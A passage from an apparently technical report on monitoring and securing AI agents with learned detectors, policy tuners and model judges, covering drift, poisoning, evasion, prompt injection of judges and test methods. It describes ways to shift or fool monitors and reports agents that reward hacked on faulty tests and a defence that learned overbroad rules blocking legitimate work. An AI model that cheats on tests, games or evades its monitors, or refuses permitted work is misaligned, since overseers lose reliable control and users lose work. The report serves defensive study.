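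One remedy is to accept some doubtful cases deliberately. Researchers call learning only from accepted cases "apple tasting", because a sorter finds out whether an apple is rotten by tasting it and learns nothing about the apples thrown away. An early method accepts some rejected cases at random, less and less often over time. *Apple Tasting* (2023) states that this method guarantees at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋) expected mistakes in T cases. Here M₊ and M₋ are the maximum numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections that the learner would make if it always learned the truth. With 10,000 cases and a maximum of five mistakes of each kind, the guaranteed limit rises from 10 mistakes when the learner always learns the truth to about 452 when it doesn't, although the actual number may be much lower.

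Jiang and colleagues instead accept borderline cases when the model is uncertain about them. They cite a study of spam filters in which random acceptance did worse than no exploration. If an agent can send money, accepting cases to learn from them could also lose money. The office could safely get some of the missing labels by having an accountant phone the suppliers behind a random sample of blocked payments.

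Complaints lead an automatic tuner to loosen rules, but they come mainly from people waiting for an agent to finish its work. When a rule blocks an agent working overnight, the agent may find another way to do the task, and nobody complains. A mistaken block can therefore stay in place for months. The same policy can become too loose for daytime requests and too strict for overnight jobs.

The signs are loosened rules that all began as complaints, and kinds of action that the gate often blocks but nobody ever investigates.

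### Normal work changes

A baseline describes how a particular model behaves with particular tools and tasks. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tests how much the model matters, using 1,198 recorded sessions from six language models. Half the sessions contained a simulated backdoor, such as a tool that secretly copied data to an outsider. Detectors trained on one model's sessions were 92.7% accurate on that model but 49.2% accurate on the others, no better than guessing.

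Timing differed most between models, while the order of steps was more stable. A detector trained on all six models and given the model's name as a feature reached 90.6%. Moving between six models from five companies is a bigger change than most upgrades, so an ordinary upgrade may harm detection less. Still, an office that switches models will probably need new training data.

Tools and tasks change even when the model doesn't. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, tested this outside AI agents, on the logs of computers that monitor and control a Chinese power grid. They trained a detector for each device and counted its false alarms over 18 weeks:

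| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after one update in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | Not updated |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

OWAD finds the few new entries that account for most of the change in the logs. An analyst checks these entries and removes real anomalies before the detector learns from the rest. The update also protects the parts of the detector that still describe normal behaviour correctly.

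Ordinary retraining did worse in a separate test on a supercomputer's logs. With limited labels, it reduced false alarms only from 2,404 to 2,238, while missed anomalies rose from 135 to 233. OWAD reduced false alarms to 1,491 and missed anomalies to 120.

An office that retrains its detector on unchecked sessions also risks teaching it to accept bad behaviour, because the detector will treat anything agents do often enough as normal. Without retraining, false alarms accumulate, often with a jump when a new model or tool arrives. If a known bad behaviour stops causing alarms after retraining but still appears in the logs, the detector has probably learned to treat it as normal.

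### How quickly a bad habit can spread

A group of agents can change its habits within a few rounds of work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and report a problem they couldn't solve. Some cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. These are results for the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

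| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |
| Work from six neighbours in a network of 256 agents, none of whom cheated | 2% |
| Work from six neighbours in the same network, at least one of whom cheated | 44% |

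An automatic check labeled code "accepted" when it passed the visible tests, and agents seem to have treated the label as permission. Of the 68 agents that saw no cheat but read a sentence explaining the check, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that had an empty team record and no such sentence. Seeing an automatic approval of a bad tool call might encourage other agents in the same way, though Vaid did not test this.

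Withdrawing the approval only partly reversed the effect. When the record added that an audit had overturned the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already labeled "accepted".

In the networks, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated was 11% in the next round and 30% three rounds later. A detector that retrained after every round and flagged only behaviour found in fewer than a tenth of sessions would have stopped flagging the cheating after one round.

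The experiments made cheating more likely, since no honest program could pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating also didn't always carry over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The results show how fast normal behaviour can change when agents share their work, but not how often this happens in companies.

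### What studies have measured so far

No published study appears to have followed a deployed agent policy over time and compared it with what its owners intended. The growth in allow-rules is some of the closest evidence, but it doesn't show which rules the owners would still endorse.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had probably replaced approvals with another kind of supervision. People who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions, so the figures don't show how much individual users changed.

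*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures whether agents exceed their authority during a single test task. Tasks that produced this behaviour at least once in four runs did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. These failures are therefore repeatable, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a policy loosens over months of updates.

### How a company can measure drift

The most direct method is to rerun a fixed set of cases with known right answers after every update. The office's must-block cases would include the forged Northgate invoice, and its must-allow cases a genuine payment to account 4471. An overall score can hide new mistakes. After its update for Apollo's tests, for example, auto mode began to miss roughly 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. At that rate, 50 must-block cases drawn from previously caught attacks would have a 64% chance of including at least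 one newly missed attack, and 150 would have a 95% chance.

The tuner must never train on these cases, or it may memorize the answers without learning the general rule. Staff will need to replace must-allow cases as the work changes, but only the policy's owners should be able to remove a must-block case.

The company can also track how much the policy permits by taking a fixed sample of, say, 10,000 possible tool calls and recording the share that the policy allows each week. A solver can prove that an update widens access, and this sample gives an idea of how much. Counting rules is misleading because a tuner might merge 40 rules for individual scripts into one rule for "python", which reduces the count but lets the agent run any program. The company should also compare each version with the last one its owners reviewed, because twelve monthly updates that each allow 5% more calls look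 minor individually but together increase the number of allowed calls by about 80%.

Some changes never appear in the rules. *KYA* (2026) describes software that stores a hash of 18 settings, including an agent's instructions, tools and model, so that even a one-line edit triggers a review. The software also compares the declared level of human supervision with the actual level, which would expose a policy that requires approvals nobody gives.

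Statistical tests can detect changes in live traffic. In OpenAI's example, Auto-review denied 7 of 720 requests. Suppose OpenAI then updated the reviewer, and it denied only 2 of the next 720. If the true rate had not changed, each of the nine denials would have been equally likely to come before or after the update, like nine coin tosses. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 2 is

2 × (1 + 9 + 36) / 2⁹ = 92/512 ≈ 18%

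so the drop could easily be luck. With five times as many requests and the same rates, the split would be 35 to 10, and the chance would fall to about 1 in 4,000. A small office may need months of data to detect even a large change. Testing every week at the usual 5% level would also produce two or three false alarms a year.

A real drop in denials can still mean either that the reviewer has become more lenient or that the agent has stopped making bad requests. Rerunning the fixed cases helps distinguish the two, because the agent's current behavior doesn't affect those cases.

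Statistical tests for shifts in a detector's scores can miss changes that matter to staff. On device A in the power grid, false alarms rose from 14 to 79, but the test did not detect a shift (p = 0.257, against the usual cutoff of 0.05).

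## Attacks on the detector and on the policy tuner

A learned security layer gives an attacker new targets because it learns from traces that contain outsiders' emails, changes its own rules, and reads logs that may contain passwords. A fixed rule, such as the office's check on account numbers, does not learn, so there are far fewer ways to attack it.

| Part of the layer | What an attacker might do | What limits the damage |
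|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add sessions that shift the baseline, so that a later attack looks normal | A cap on each source's share, robust statistics |
| Inputs | Disguise harmful work as normal work, or hide instructions in text that a judge reads | Checks on arguments and their sources, fixed rules |
| Feedback channel | File false reports, so that rules loosen or legitimate work stops | More evidence for each change, limits per reporter |
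| Update path | Alter the policy, the stored lessons or the model itself | Storage that the agent can't write to, comparison with the approved version |
| Logs | Steal the recorded traces | Removal of secrets before storage, early deletion |

Anyone who can email the office can reach the training data and the inputs. Usually only users can reach the feedback channel, and only someone with access to the company's systems can reach the update path. But an agent may have that access too, and if it can edit the file that holds its own policy, an injection can make it grant itself permissions.

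Feedback is easy to corrupt when there is little of it. Kim and colleagues designed LiSA for settings where users report mistakes only occasionally. If an office receives ten reports a month, three false ones make up 30% of the evidence. LiSA still performed fairly well when the experimenters reversed 20% of reports at random. That test probably understates the risk, because an attacker would aim every false report at the same rule.

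### Logs full of secrets

A payroll agent and a sales agent may each have access to only part of a company's data, but a detector that monitors both needs the traces of both. Its log store can therefore be a more valuable target than either agent. The store also contains any passwords and access tokens that appear in tool results.

Software can replace recognisable secrets with placeholders before it stores a trace, and delete the raw text once it has extracted the features the detector needs. A model that judges traces should also have no tool that sends data out. Otherwise it is another agent that hostile text could cause to leak the secrets it holds. Christodorescu and colleagues review 11 attacks on agent products, including data theft through Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code.

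Stored lessons need the same care as logs. The instructions for *SafeCoEvo* forbid the model to save credentials, private data or the exact text of an attack in its memory. A saved injection could return to a model's prompt months later. But this protection depends on a language model following its instructions, so a separate filter should check what it saves.

### How far poisoned data can move a baseline

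Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out exactly how far an attacker can push a very simple detector. The detector represents each event as a point and averages the last *n* points to get a centre *c*. It flags any event that lies further from *c* than a fixed radius *r*. Events that pass are added to the average, and older data drop out. In the version that is easiest to analyse, a new event *x* moves the centre as follows:

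*c*(new) = *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*

The attacker's best choice is an event at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack. The detector accepts this event, which moves the centre by *r*/*n*. After *i* such events with no normal ones in between, the centre has moved by *i*/*n* radii. With *n* = 1,000, it takes 3,000 such events to move the centre by three radii.

A detector that never discards old data is harder to move, because each new event counts for less. Its centre moves by at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii, so the same shift takes at least 19,000 events. But it also adapts very slowly when the work changes.

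Normal events pull the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of all events and *D* the distance the centre has moved, in radii. The average change in *D* per event is

[ν − (1 − ν)*D*]/*n*

The push and the pull balance when *D* = ν/(1 − ν). However long the attack lasts, the centre moves no further than that on average.

Suppose the office's payments average €900 and the detector flags anything above €2,100, so the radius is €1,200. A dishonest supplier wants a fake invoice for €2,700 to pass, so it first submits a series of invoices just under the limit. These have to raise the centre by €600, or half the radius, for the fake invoice to pass.

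| Attacker's share of payments | Largest average shift, in radii | Highest amount that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | €2,163 |
| 10% | 0.111 | €2,233 |
| 20% | 0.25 | €2,400 |
| 33.3% | 0.5 | €2,700 |

The supplier would need a third of the office's payments. Capping each supplier's share of the training data at 5% limits the gain to about €63.

This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting normal payments as the centre moves. In fact, once the centre reaches €1,500, the detector flags every payment below €300. Those payments no longer pull the centre back, so the attack speeds up, but the false alarms also reveal it. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a detector that returns to a safe baseline when its false positive rate exceeds a limit α. The bound on the average shift becomes

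*D* ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, barely more than before. The limit on false alarms helps most when the attacker's share is large. If the office's normal payments follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €300, a limit of 0.5% would stop the attack when the centre reached about €1,327, well below the €1,500 the supplier needs.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 real exploits, which are inputs that take over a vulnerable program. An attacker who controlled all new data could get an exploit accepted by replacing between 2% and 35% of the training points. The formula predicted that an attacker who controlled only part of the traffic would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of it, depending on the exploit. In a simulation of the hardest exploit, the attack failed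 when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

The guarantee requires clean starting data and a fixed radius. Kloft and Laskov warn that a radius that adjusts itself could also be poisoned. The cap on the attacker's share is probably the hardest condition for an office to meet. A thief with 50 email addresses may look like 50 sources, so the cap should apply to verified suppliers. If the detector keeps a separate baseline for each supplier, a dishonest supplier controls nearly all the data behind his own baseline.

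### Robust statistics and guard memories

A single extreme value can easily move a mean. The payments €800, €850, €900, €950 and €1,000 have a mean and a median of €900. If an attacker replaces the last one with €2,100, the mean rises to €1,120 but the median stays at €900.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) made an early case for using robust statistics in security. They studied a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in a network's traffic and flags whatever doesn't fit them. An attacker can add irregular traffic in advance so that the detector learns to treat it as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the detector's usual measure of spread with one based on medians, and such poisoning then had little effect. This protection works only if most of the data is clean. Robust methods may also discount rare but legitimate work, such as year-end accounts.

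Recent tests on AI agents have focused more on stored memories than on detectors trained on traces. *Membrane* (2026) describes a guard that stores lessons about harmful requests alongside similar harmless ones. After 80 clean cases, the experimenters corrupted up to 20% of the later ones. The attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

Poisoned lessons had little influence because the guard seldom retrieved them, and a separate check removed more than a third of those it did retrieve. Even an attacker who could write directly into the memory did not raise the success rate above 2.5%, because the guard treats retrieved lessons as advice. The test used chat requests instead of tool calls and did not include attackers who also knew the guard's prompt.

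*ExpGuard* (2026) adds a check just before an agent reuses a lesson from an old trace. It estimates whether the lesson could enable an attack or spoil the current task, and repairs risky lessons using their source and evidence from the task. This can catch a lesson that looked harmless when the agent saved it.

### Harm that looks like ordinary work

In an evasion attack, the attacker finds harmful behaviour that the detector already accepts, without altering the training data. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied detectors that monitor a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening files or sending data. One such detector, pH, recorded every sequence of six consecutive calls during normal operation and raised an alarm when too many new sequences appeared.

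Wagner and Soto showed that an attacker who has taken over a program can imitate its usual sequence of calls while doing something else. Nearly every system call can serve as harmless padding to make an unusual sequence look familiar. Most detectors of the time also ignored the arguments of calls, so opening a software library looked the same as opening the password file. Wagner and Soto modified an existing attack program so that the detector pH did not detect it.

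The more varied an agent's normal work is, the more sequences of tool calls an attacker can use without being detected. Suppose an agent has ten tools, so that 1,000 different sequences of three calls are possible. An agent with a fixed procedure might use eight of those sequences in normal work, while an office agent might use 600 in a year. If a detector accepts every sequence it has observed, an attacker can choose from the office agent's 600. A narrower baseline would leave fewer choices but cause more false alarms whenever someone gives the agent a new kind of task.

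Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker controls each call exactly. A prompt injection gives looser control, because the agent may ignore it or add steps of its own. But some attacks don't need to control the steps. With the forged Northgate invoice, the agent does its normal work, and only the account number is wrong.

The attacker can disguise the sequence of calls, but the money must still reach an account he controls, so checks on arguments and where they came from are harder to evade than checks on the order of calls. A daily limit on total payments also helps, because disguised payments count towards it too. None of these checks needs to be secret. Wagner and Soto, like Kloft and Laskov, assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, and a company should assume the same.

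### Making the defence block legitimate work

An attacker may want the detector to raise an alarm. If a policy tuner tightens rules automatically after each attack, he can stage an attack that resembles the work he wants to stop. A rival of the supplier Northgate might send the office a series of clumsy forgeries in Northgate's name. If the tuner responds by blocking every payment that mentions Northgate, the real Northgate doesn't get paid.

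*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) demonstrates an attack on software that writes filters against computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. The software collects suspicious traffic, looks for strings that recur in it and blocks all later traffic containing them. An attacker can include part of a normal request in traffic that looks suspicious, and the software then writes a filter that blocks the normal request.

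Chung and Mok tested the attack on a system called Autograph, using recorded traffic and requests for three web pages. In every workable configuration, at least eight of ten rounds produced a filter that would block the chosen page. Many of these filters would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer, then a widely used browser. Chung and Mok had added the three requests to Autograph's list of normal content that it must not block, but the attack used fragments that the list didn't cover.

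Checking new rules against past traffic isn't enough either. An attacker can trick the system into creating a filter for something that doesn't exist yet, such as a web address containing next month's date. The filter passes the check because it blocks nothing in the records. Chung and Mok (2007) later described two more attacks that such checks can't stop. At the office, replaying last year's payments would not expose a rule that blocks next year's invoice numbers.

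Chung and Mok traced the problem to filters that match any recurring feature, whether or not it contributes to the harm. They concluded that the Vigilante system avoids this weakness because it replays an attack in isolation and identifies which input properties the attack needs to succeed.

Twenty years later, *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) found a similar weakness in SED, a defence that uses a language model to write security rules from harmful traces. In a simulated office chat, a hidden instruction made the agent add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but often wrote a rule against adding people in general.

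| | With SED's normal memory | After one planted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests to add or invite people completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs that refused at least one such request | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In a second batch of runs, 52% of the requests succeeded after the attack instead of 36%. Unrelated tasks still worked. SED also still blocked the injection in all 60 attempts, so testing only security would not have revealed the problem. The harm decreased somewhat during later benign use, but the bad rule stayed in memory.

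The attack works only if the agent first obeys the injection, because SED learns only from harmful traces. Three newer models that Noor and Jiang tried, including Kimi-K3, resisted the injection, so SED had nothing to learn from. The same damage can also occur without an attacker, because SED's judge sometimes labels a legitimate but sensitive action as harmful and writes a rule against it.

Noor and Jiang reduced the problem with a check on each new rule. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the kind the rule affects, and a model judges whether the rule would reject them. Ordinary code also checks whether the rule takes account of who asked for the action. If the rule is too broad, the model gets two chances to narrow it. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were already narrow enough, the model narrowed nine sufficiently, and one stayed too broad. Since a model invents the requests,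 they can include work that isn't in any log yet.

An attacker can also cause legitimate work to be blocked as a step towards a more serious attack. Kloft and Laskov note that an attacker can send so much junk that the operators switch the detector off. Staff who can't pay their suppliers may demand a broad exception, which the attacker can use. An emergency exception should therefore cover only the blocked task and expire within hours.

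### Judges that read hostile text

A language model used as a judge receives its instructions and the material it judges as one stream of text. Developers can mark the two parts, but nothing forces the model to treat the material only as data. A judge that reads an attacker's email is therefore open to prompt injection, just like the agent it supervises. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with web browsers, which track where each script came from and restrict it accordingly. Agents have no equally reliable way to trace an instruction to its source.

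The consequences are worse for a model that writes policy, because its rules outlast the session. Reusing stored verdicts has a similar effect. Fleming and colleagues suggest saving time by storing policies that the judge approved automatically and applying them to identical requests without running the judge again. One successful injection could then keep working long after the hostile text is gone.

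There are few measurements of how often such attacks succeed. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review, while Noor and Jiang failed to deceive SED's judge with forged evidence. Neither result gives a general success rate, so a company should assume that some injections will work and limit what they can do.

**Withholding untrusted text** from the judge stops an injection from reaching it directly. Auto mode does this by removing tool results. Without that text, the judge may lack the information to determine whose job the agent is cancelling or which account belongs to Northgate. An injection can also still reach the judge if the agent copies hostile text into the arguments of a tool call, which the judge does read.

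With **fixed output fields**, one model reads the email and returns only certain values, such as an amount and an account number, and the judge sees those values instead of the email. A sentence like "the director has approved this" doesn't fit into a field for numbers. But the thief can still choose the number, and the judge doesn't see anything the fields leave out, such as a note that the invoice replaces an earlier one. Adding a free-text field would restore that context but would also let injected text reach the judge again.

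**Deterministic final decisions** leave the verdict to ordinary code, which needs reliable facts and a comparison written in advance. A model can still easily influence the verdict. In the design by Fleming and colleagues, code compares a task's risk and uncertainty with fixed thresholds, but the judge model supplies both numbers. An injection that makes the judge report low values for both would avoid human review.

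This is partly avoidable. The tools' risk scores are fixed, so code could calculate the task's risk instead, and any policy that used a high-risk tool would go to a person for review. The uncertainty would still depend on the judge, so it should only be a reason for more review.

The defences work best together. For the forged invoice, a model can extract the account number 9026, and code can compare it with 4471 in the supplier database. The numbers differ, so the payment stops regardless of what else the email contains. This loses little context because the office knows in advance which comparison matters. An unusual request, such as a refund split between two subsidiaries, may not fit the fields or the rule, so a person would have to decide.

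In another approach, the agent writes its plan as a program before carrying it out. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two systems of this kind, CaMeL and FIDES. Ordinary software can check where data would flow in the program. This requires tools with clear meanings, such as "send payment", so it doesn't suit an agent that works by clicking on a screen.

### What an attacker gains by capturing the layer

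The layer reduces the expected total loss if *B* is greater than *qG*, where *B* is the loss it prevents each month, *q* is the monthly chance that an attacker takes control of it, and *G* is the extra loss that would result.

Suppose the office receives one forged invoice for €1,840 a month and the layer stops 83% of them, so *B* is about €1,530. The other figures here are illustrative:

- **The layer can only tighten.** An attacker who captures it blocks all payments for two days, which costs €2,000. The layer is still worthwhile unless this happens in more than about three months out of four.
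- **The layer can also grant.** An attacker obtains an allow-rule for payments to any account below €5,000 and sends 40 of them before anyone notices, for a loss of nearly €200,000. The layer is worthwhile only if the monthly chance of capture is below about 0.8%, or roughly once in 11 years.

No company can estimate *q* precisely enough to be confident of the second condition. It is much easier to reduce *G*.

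However, tightening a policy can also do harm. Blocking a hospital's agent from ordering medicine, for example, could do more harm than most thefts. A layer that can only tighten policies is safest where people can quickly approve urgent work by another route.

A layer may also have more power to permit actions than its designers intend. A permission gate that adds a check to existing rules can only block actions. If the same gate replaces a person's approval, each "allow" grants permission, and an attacker who deceives the gate can get any action approved that the person would have stopped.

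In either case, rules outside the layer's control can limit the damage, such as a frozen, verified policy or the office's rule on matching accounts. If the matching rule is in force and the supplier database can't be altered, an attacker who controls the policy tuner could approve any number of payments, but only to accounts that the office already has on file.

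## Testing the system before relying on it

Before an office lets a learned layer approve payments, it needs to know how often the layer fails on the office's own work. Published error rates rarely show this, because they come from other tasks and attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the training process used information that would not be available in practice, such as details of the test data.

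A sensible order for the tests is:

| Step | Reason | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the threats, the measures and the acceptable error rates | Results look better if people choose the measure afterwards | Reporting accuracy when nearly all actions are harmless |
| 2. Set test data aside by task, tool and date | The system will face work it has never processed | Mistaking memory for skill |
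| 3. Fix every threshold before opening the test data | Tuning on the test makes it part of the training | A threshold that works only on the test |
| 4. Run simpler alternatives on the same cases | A learned layer adds cost and new risks | Crediting the model with what a fixed rule would do |
| 5. Test the whole path from request to effect | Some actions never reach the classifier | Treating the classifier's miss rate as the system's |
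| 6. Calculate intervals from independent cases | Repeats of one attack add little information | Treating a lucky zero as proof |
| 7. Let attackers adapt | Real attackers try again after a failure | Measuring resistance only to old attacks |
| 8. Run the update loop over months of traffic | Updates can undo earlier protection | Approving a system that later loosens |
| 9. Run it in shadow on live traffic | A laboratory leaves out much of the real work | Discovering the false alarms after release |

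Step 3 is easy to get wrong. For example, the figures in Agent-Sentry's abstract come from traces that its developers also used to fit the system.

In an example of step 4, Arp and colleagues report that VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security holes in source code, did worse than a simple linear classifier on the same data. The office can use its rule on matching accounts as the baseline. If the rule alone stops as many forged payments as the rule and a detector together, the detector isn't worth running for that threat.

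### Keeping the test data separate

Each task should go entirely into either the training data or the test data. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, sharing tasks between the two was enough on its own to raise one detector's AUROC by 25.8 percentage points. The office should also keep a few tools out of the training data and use them only for testing, because it will add tools after it installs the detector.

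The dates of the training and test data matter as much as the tasks. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. A detector called Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 when training and test data both came from all five years, but 0.47 when it trained on 2014 and was tested on the later years. Mixing the years lets a detector learn from one version of a malicious program and then recognise close variants of it in the test. An office would make the same mistake if it split a wave of similar forged invoices at random between training and test data, because on the first day of a real wave the detector would have had no examples of them.

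Part of that fall is due to four years without retraining. A company that plans to retrain every month should also retrain monthly during the test.

Kan and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

1. **All training data is older than all test data.**
2. **Harmless and harmful examples come from the same period.** Otherwise a detector may learn to recognise dates, for instance from functions that exist only in newer versions of Android. A company that combined its own logs from November with attack traces from last year's benchmark might train a detector to recognise an old language model.
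3. **The test has a realistic share of attacks.** When Kan and colleagues mixed the years and made 90% of the apps malicious in both training and testing, Drebin's score rose to 0.98.

The third condition is hard to meet for agents. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a realistic test set of 10,000 actions contains about one attack. The office can instead measure recall on a large set of attacks and the false positive rate on a large set of ordinary work, then calculate precision for several plausible attack rates.

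A detector can also score well by learning where the data came from. Arp and colleagues trained the malware detector Drebin on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malicious ones. When both kinds came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. In the first test, the web address of Google's store had been one of the strongest signs of a harmless app. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the problem.

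### Following actions through the whole path

Let *u* be the share of dangerous actions that never reach the classifier, and *m* the classifier's miss rate on the rest. The miss rate of the whole system is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*

In AmPermBench, the unchecked share *u* was 35.9% because auto mode did not check file edits. The classifier's miss rate *m* was 70.3%, which brought the overall miss rate to 81.0%. Even if the classifier's miss rate had been only 17%, the system would still have missed 47%.

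To find actions that bypass a gate, testers need a record of every change the agent makes. Ji and colleagues replaced the real command-line tools with imitations that logged each change. They then confirmed from auto mode's debugging log that the classifier had not run on the file edits. The office could build a copy of its systems with fake money, compare its state before and after each session, and check each change against the gate's decisions. Any change without a matching decision is a bypass. The test should include allow-rules, helper agents, scheduled jobs, and sessions in which the gate times out.

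Testers should also run every attack with the layer switched off, to check that the attack works. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested the rule system Progent with a small language model as the agent. No injection succeeded in the simulated office workspace, with or without Progent. In one session, the agent read a calendar entry with a hidden instruction to forward a security code, ignored the instruction and listed the user's appointments. Readers who saw only the results with Progent might have credited it with stopping attacks that also failed without it.

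### What small samples allow

Anthropic's 17% miss rate for overeager actions corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For nine misses out of 52, this gives 9% to 30%. Five misses would give 4% to 21%. These ranges overlap so much that a new version with five misses on another 52 cases might be no better than the old one.

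When no attack succeeds in a test, the calculation Gao uses to certify a false positive rate gives an upper bound on the true success rate. In the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded in 720 attempts against any of the Claude models with auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰, where *p* is the true success rate. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with the result. For *n* attempts with no successes, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

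But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. A model that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it again, so the ten attempts are not independent. If each scenario counts as one trial, *n* is 72 and the limit is about 4%.

The answer probably lies between the two. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario, ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios count as about 720/(1 + 9ρ) independent attempts. If ρ = 0.5, that is about 131 independent attempts, and the limit is 2.3%. These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

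Even a firm limit would not show how much auto mode helped. Across the three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without it. If auto mode had made no difference, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that both successes fell in the runs without it.

Repeats matter less when each case has few of them. Ji and colleagues resampled whole prompts to keep related actions together, and got an interval of 74% to 87% for the overall miss rate. Treating every action as independent gives almost the same range, probably because the average prompt led to only two actions.

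With a fixed budget, an office should add more scenarios before adding more repeats. If 300 different attacks all fail, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 1%. If the office instead tries 30 attacks ten times each and every attempt fails, the results may only support a limit of about 10%.

Some repeats are still necessary because language models vary from run to run. Noor and Jiang ran two batches and measured the share of legitimate requests completed after poisoning, with Wilson intervals of 24% to 50% and 38% to 65%. These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat all 50 requests in a batch as independent, although each group of five depended on the same learned rules. Noor and Jiang therefore compared each defence only with an undefended run from the same batch. An office that compares two versions of a policy should likewise test both in the same batch.

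The best defence can also depend on the agent model. Noor and Jiang tried two remedies for overly broad rules: their automatic check on new rules, and a method that shows the rule writer a similar harmless example. With one agent model, the check raised completed requests to 88%, against 82% for the example method. With another model, the check reached 60% and the example method 72%.

### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

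A fixed set of attacks tests a defence only against messages written beforehand, often for use against a different defence. A thief whose first forged invoice fails can change the wording and send another, and he needs only one to work. Developers may also have trained the defence on the published attacks or adjusted it until it passed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get forbidden answers from a model. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive attack that repeatedly proposes several messages, scores the results and revises the best ones. It raised the success rate above 90% for most of the defences.

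Two defences that add reminders to the agent's prompt let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Three of four detectors that screen text for injections failed against more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth failed against 71%. One successful message told the agent that company policy required it to delete a tracking file whenever it moved a calendar appointment. This reads like ordinary office procedure, so a detector strict enough to flag it would probably flag many legitimate instructions too.

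Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected set. The automated search broke 69% of the same scenarios.

These rates don't predict how often a thief who sends one email will succeed. The attackers had a lot of computing power, and they could see the confidence score after each attempt when they attacked the detectors. None of the 12 defences was a set of fixed rules on tool calls, such as Progent's.

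Testing each attack only once can greatly understate the risk from persistent attackers. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, from an adaptive test on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some scenarios resisted even repeated attempts.

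### What later tests found

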